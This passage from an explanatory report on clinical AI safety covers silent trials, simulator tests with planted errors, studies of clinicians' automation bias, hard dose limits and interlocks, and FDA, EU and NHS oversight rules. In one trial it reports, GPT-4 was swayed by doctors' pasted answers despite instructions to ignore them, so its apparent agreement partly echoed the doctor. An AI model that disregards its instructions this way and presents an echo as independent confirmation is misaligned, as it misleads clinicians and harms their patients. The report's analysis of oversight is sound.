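| 9.9.1 | Registered 9.91, with no warning |
| 10.09 | Registered 10, with no warning |

In the second case, the pump had read the number as 2001. The design choices behind these defects were dangerous only in combination, a kind of problem that FMEA tends to miss. The researchers tried the same keys on another manufacturer's pump and found similar defects. Masci and colleagues checked only part of the software, and they had its source code, which outsiders seldom get. In *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada*, Jean (2025) names manufacturers' secrecy about their designs as one reason formal checking has not spread further.

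For the insulin pump, a useful rule would be that it never delivers a rate the nurse has not seen. A formal check of that rule would consider every order in which results and key presses could arrive, so it would find the fourth flaw however rarely it occurred. But a formal check covers only the rules that somebody wrote down, so if nobody thinks of a rule about food, the pump can pass every check and still have the second flaw.

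### Running a model without showing its output

None of these methods is well suited to the fifth flaw, because the code that runs the model may be free of bugs. The fault is in what the model learned from its training data, so finding it requires data from the patients on whom the hospital will use the model. In a silent trial, the model runs on live hospital data, but clinicians do not see its output. The hospital can then compare the output with what happens to the patients without putting anyone at risk.

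A review cited in *STEP* (2026), a paper about silent trials in pathology, found 75 silent trials in 16 countries. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, notes that silent trials vary in their methods and that no formal guidance exists. Project CANAIRI is writing guidance, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

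Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes the design. The model made a prediction for each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them, then compared them with the actual stays month by month. Hiding them mattered because a doctor who saw a prediction of five days might have planned to discharge the child on the fifth day, making the prediction come true.

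Monthly accuracy figures can reveal a sudden failure but not a small decline. The trial averaged about 175 admissions a month. If a model is right 80% of the time, chance alone can move its measured accuracy for 175 patients by about six percentage points in either direction.

Testing at the hospital can also reveal faults in the software around a model. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports that models performed differently under different versions of a standard software library, because the versions processed images differently. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* reports that its system had filled in missing data one way during training and another way during testing. The mismatch changed a standard measure of accuracy by 0.13, on a scale where 0.5 is chance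 and 1 is perfect. The system had also taken two laboratory values from the wrong source. None of these faults produced an error message, and the researchers found them only by inspecting the system's output.

A silent trial of the insulin pump would be harder to interpret than the one at Great Ormond Street. A hospital eventually learns how long a child stays, but it can't observe the effect of a recommended dose, because the patient receives the nurse's dose instead. Suppose the model recommends 4 units an hour and the nurse gives 2. If the patient's blood sugar falls too low anyway, 4 would almost certainly have been worse. If it stays high, 4 might have been right or might have been far too much.

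The trial could still expose the fifth flaw if the hospital looked at patients with kidney failure separately. Many of them would have low blood sugar on less insulin than the model had recommended. An overall average could easily hide this, since most patients have healthy kidneys. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends checking subgroups in this way during silent running and estimating how many alerts the model would produce.

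### Planting errors to test nurse and pump together

Nobody sees the output in a silent trial, so the trial can't show whether nurses would accept a bad recommendation. Once the pump displays its recommendations, a high acceptance rate could mean either that the model is good or that nurses have stopped checking. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* therefore suggests testing users for automation bias after the silent trial and before a limited pilot.

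The hospital can do this by planting wrong recommendations, as researchers do in experiments, but using its own staff and the real screen. It should do so in a simulator, since a planted error on a ward could kill someone. Suppose 20 nurses each treat 30 simulated patients, and the pump recommends a dangerously high rate for three of them. The nurses accept 24 of the 60 dangerous recommendations, or 40%. If the silent trial found that the model makes such a recommendation once in 200 times, then:

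dangerous rates started = 1/200 × 40% = 1 in 500 recommendations

A hospital whose pumps made 2,000 recommendations a week could expect about four dangerous rates a week. This estimate depends on the results of both tests. It is imprecise, because with 60 planted errors the 40% has a margin of at least 12 percentage points either way. As with the published experiments, it may also be too low, because bad recommendations would be much rarer on a ward than in the test.

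The estimate also applies only to one hospital and one version of the pump. A new model could change how often the recommendations are dangerous, and a redesigned screen could change how often nurses accept them. Another hospital would need its own figures, and probably its own settings. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) warns that a hospital can't simply reuse thresholds chosen at another, and that testing before release does not replace monitoring afterwards.

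## What makes a clinician's check of a recommendation effective?

In the simulated test of the insulin pump, nurses accepted 40% of the dangerous recommendations. Telling them to check more carefully may not be enough, because Skitka's students followed their computer aid even though they knew it could be wrong. A better response depends on why the nurses accepted the recommendations.

### Four things a check needs

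To catch a wrong insulin rate, a nurse needs time to check it, information that doesn't come from the pump, the skill to judge that information, and the authority to stop the infusion. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on the safety of healthcare AI, cites work that lists similar requirements and concludes that having a clinician present is not enough.

| Need | A case where it was missing |
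| --- | --- |
| Time | The pharmacist who approved Felicity's blood thinner was behind with her work. |
| Independent information | The Therac-25 operator at Tyler had only the machine's own readings. |
| Skill | The nurse who gave 38½ tablets was covering a shift on an unfamiliar ward. |
| Power to stop | GPs noticed missing discharge summaries but often didn't know whom to contact. |

A check can fail if any one of these four conditions is not met, so a remedy that fixes only one has a limited effect. If each condition is met for 90% of wrong recommendations, independently of the others, all four are met for 66% (0.9⁴). Guaranteeing one condition raises this to only 73% (0.9³).

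### Deciding before seeing the advice

One popular idea is to make clinicians give their own answer before the software shows its own. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this on 48 doctors and final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI whose accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60%, then 50%, then zero on the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each sound. The other half answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

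Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help. On the last ten sounds, when the AI was always wrong, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The first group therefore agreed with a wrong recommendation in 48% of cases. Their initial answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the start, so they often changed a right answer to a wrong one.

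These participants could replay each recording as often as they liked and had formed a view without the AI, but they seem to have lacked a reason to trust that view. Schlicker and colleagues had told them that the AI was 96% accurate in testing, and the participants' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 volunteered afterwards that the AI had become less reliable.

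The initial answers could still be useful to someone else. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. With two possible answers, they disagree with the AI when exactly one of them is wrong:

AI right 90% of the time: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% disagreement

AI always wrong: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 80% disagreement

A hospital that collected first answers from all its doctors would see this change quickly, even if no individual doctor did. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to spot such a decline.

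Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American doctors each assess up to six written cases separately from a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The AI went first in one group and the doctor went first in the other. After both assessments, the AI produced a synthesis that listed where the two agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

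| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Whether the doctor or the AI went first made no clear difference to the overall score. Doctors scored 3.0 points higher when the AI went first, but the confidence interval ran from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

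The 75% comes from the doctor-first group's answers before they saw the AI's, so some of that group's gain may come from looking at the case a second time. The AI also did some harm. In the doctor-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases (about 8% of the total) after the doctor consulted the AI, and rose in 52.

The assessments were also less independent than Everett and colleagues had intended. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and these answers sometimes influenced the AI despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor may therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it partly repeats the doctor's own answer. Designers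 could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and hiding the result until the doctor has committed to an answer.

This trial included no planted errors, and the AI was usually right, so relying on it mostly helped. The result therefore doesn't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

### Rating each recommendation

Clinicians can't check every recommendation thoroughly, so another approach is to tell them which ones most need checking. Suppose again that one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, and that a warning light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 2% of correct ones. A nurse who checks only the red ones will make about 26 checks for each error found. At 30 seconds a check, that takes 13 minutes per error, compared with more than eight hours if the nurse checks every recommendation.

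*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a randomised trial of such a traffic light, run by the same team as the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. In it, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard medical benchmark, plus a percentage rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

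The physicians with these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In the heart-sound experiment, a stated accuracy of 96% may have made participants trust the AI too much, so the traffic light probably contributed more than the benchmark figure, but that is a guess.

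The researchers set the traffic light by averaging ratings from three language models. These were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, so one of the three was rating its own recommendations. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if all three models gave 100%, and orange otherwise. Averaging can hide a disagreement. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 90% and the ratings were 99%, 99% and 75%, the average would be 91% and the light would be orange.

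When the light fails to mark a wrong recommendation red, a doctor may also check it less carefully than a doctor with no light would. Suppose doctors reject half of all wrong recommendations without a light, but with one they reject 70% of those it marks red and 30% of those it doesn't.

| Wrong recommendations marked red | Wrong recommendations that doctors reject |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% |
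| 30% | 42% |

With these numbers, a light that marks fewer than half of the errors does more harm than good. How many it marks depends on the kind of error. The researchers wrote the errors used in the trial, and a model may easily detect a mistake that someone has inserted into its answer. The mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own may be harder to detect, because other models trained on similar text may also treat them as correct. None of the three models can examine the patient, so their ratings are not fully independent information. A hospital would need to measure how often the light is right about real errors before relying on it.

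### Withholding doubtful advice

Software can also hide a recommendation that is likely to be wrong and leave the decision to the clinician. Developers often assume that the clinician then decides as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested that assumption with clinicians treating acute respiratory failure.

The 259 clinicians each treated nine simulated patients based on real cases. Any patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's scores for all three conditions, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of doubtful scores. The table covers only conditions with a doubtful score.

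| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments omitted | Unneeded treatments given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Doubtful scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Doubtful scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra omitted treatments. The difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) could be due to chance, but the rise in omitted treatments is unlikely to be. Undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it, according to the study.

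When the AI showed no score for pneumonia, clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it, even though they had all ticked a box to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Clinicians who had used decision aids before omitted treatments at a rate only 2 points higher with the AI than without it, compared with 13 points for the others. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity may not explain the difference.

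These results are close to a best case for withholding predictions. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones so that the selection wasn't perfect. Software in a hospital has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and hide more of the correct ones.

### Explanations and training

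An explanation might help a clinician judge a recommendation by exposing a mistake in the reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. Some worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

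| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain is too large to attribute to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise and correct the model's mistakes. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists followed wrong advice far less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but about as often as they did with hardly any explanation.

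Some of the gain may also come from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was right, the step-by-step format still had an advantage. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but this excluded the cases in which the format could matter most.

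The list of five did worst, although listing alternatives is standard medical practice and seems likely to keep doctors open to other possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so people are less likely to think of anything that isn't on it.

Other experiments are less encouraging about explanations. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice and that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

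This suggests that an explanation should make the advice easier to check rather than more persuasive. In the invented heparin case, the screen showed a rate of 21.1 mL/h, which looked plausible. If it had also shown "12 × 176 kg ÷ 100", the nurse could have compared 176 kg with the person in the bed. A fluent paragraph about why heparin suits this patient would have been less useful for that check, even though it explained more.

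There is little evidence that training fixes automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* showed that doctors who had taken a course in judging AI output still did much worse when some of the advice was wrong. Medical schools are starting to teach the subject earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limitations with practice using a chatbot. It also notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is limited.

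### Safeguards that work without attention

Some safeguards work even if the operator is exhausted or completely trusts the software. The simplest is a hard dose limit, which blocks any order above a set amount. Choosing that amount is difficult. In an invented example, a hospital's orders for one drug over a year include 10 accidental tenfold overdoses and 30 accidental double doses. Some other patients have a good reason for an unusually high dose.

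| Limit, as a multiple of the usual dose | Errors blocked | Legitimate orders blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 40 | 200 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 |

The lowest limit stops every error, but five out of six blocks delay proper treatment. The delay can be serious, as in the antibiotic and warfarin trial that researchers stopped early. With the highest limit, 10 of the 11 blocks catch real errors, so staff have good reason to take each one seriously. But this limit lets every double dose through, and most of the overdoses in Panama were about double.

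Frequent blocks also encourage workarounds. A doctor might split one large dose into two orders, or a nurse might run the pump without its drug library, which also removes every other limit. The Panama overdoses began with a workaround for the four-block limit. A hospital can make workarounds less tempting by letting a pharmacist or senior doctor quickly review and release a blocked order. This brings back a human check, but for 11 orders a year instead of thousands.

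An interlock can act on a physical measurement instead of an order. The circuits on the Therac-20, for example, kept the beam off when the software had set it up wrongly. The hypothetical insulin pump could have a separate glucose sensor that stops the infusion when blood sugar falls below a fixed level. This would reduce the harm from all five of the pump's flaws, including ones that nobody had found, because it responds to the patient's condition rather than to a particular mistake. However, a faulty sensor would sometimes stop insulin that a patient needs, and nurses who had seen several false stops might disconnect the sensor.

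An independent calculation catches errors that are too small for a hard limit to catch. A second program could calculate the treatment time or infusion rate separately and block the treatment if the two answers differ by more than, say, 5%. Its inputs have to be independent as well. In the heparin case, a second calculator would also have used the wrong weight of 176 kg and produced the same rate of 21.1 mL/h. Comparing the new weight with the previous day's would have caught the error. A hand calculation needs no extra software, but a hurried department may skip it.

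These safeguards suit doses, positions and times, which a machine can measure or compare as numbers. A diagnosis usually can't be checked this way. No fixed limit determines whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer, so checking a diagnosis made with software depends more on a second reader, a further test or the clinician's own judgement.

### American rules on independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software's recommendations can decide whether the FDA regulates it. A 2016 law removed some decision aids from the legal definition of a medical device, but only those that meet all four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets the law. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 and updated it on 29 January.

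| Criterion | Software that would not meet it |
| --- | --- |
| 1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors | A program that marks suspicious spots on mammograms |
| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information | A program that uses data with no accepted relevance to the patient's care |
| 3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement | A program that advises patients directly |
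| 4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software | A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours |

The 2022 version of the guidance interpreted the third criterion as requiring a list of options. Under the 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA also dropped wording that excluded software that produces a risk score, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates For Digital Health And Wellness*.

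The FDA now deals with urgent decisions mainly under the fourth criterion. It reasons that automation bias gets worse when a clinician has no time to consider other information, so it doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions open to independent review. A sepsis alert would probably remain a device for this reason. The FDA recommends that developers meet the criterion by describing the software's data and methods in plain language and pointing out missing or unexpected inputs for each patient.

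Supporters of the change have a reasonable case. The law firm Covington notes in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that under the old approach developers seemed to have to offer a list of options even when only one made medical sense. Critics had also argued that the FDA was adding conditions that Congress never wrote. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment also gives the change some support, since radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the agency wanted to get out of the way of tools that doctors find useful, according to Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026).

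The first objection is that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". National Law Review also points out that the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. Clinicians often need to check whether another option exists. If the software wrongly rules out an alternative, the clinician sees a single answer and no sign that anything is missing.

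The fourth criterion also concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, not what they actually do. In the heart-sound experiment, people had unlimited time and access to the original recording, and they still changed correct answers to wrong ones. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but a developer could meet the criterion without measuring how often users catch a wrong recommendation. Covington adds that the FDA has not said which decisions are time-critical or how the criteria apply to generative AI.

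The FDA has since asked for views on generative AI in medical devices and plans to develop a policy. It received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

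### European and British rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

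Articles 14 and 26 cover the clinician's skill and power to stop the system. They cover time in less detail, so a hospital could formally comply while giving a radiologist 100 scans to check in an afternoon. Awareness of automation bias also seems to be a weak protection, judging by the trained physicians in Pakistan. Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the date to 2 August 2028.

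European device law already ranks the ways to control a risk. Manufacturers must first remove the risk through safe design as far as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. A manufacturer that could build in a hard dose limit should therefore not simply tell nurses to check the dose.

In England, two NHS standards apply to health software whether or not it counts as a medical device. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that install and use the software. Both require a safety case, a log of hazards and the measures that control them, and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician.

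Neither standard sets out how a clinician should review a recommendation. They are useful because they make someone write down what the system's safety depends on. If the log for the insulin pump lists "nurse checks the rate" as the control for a dangerous recommendation, the safety officer can ask how often that works. The simulator test would show that it fails too often to be the only control. But the officer has to ask, and HSSIB found that no national body makes sure hospitals follow the standards.
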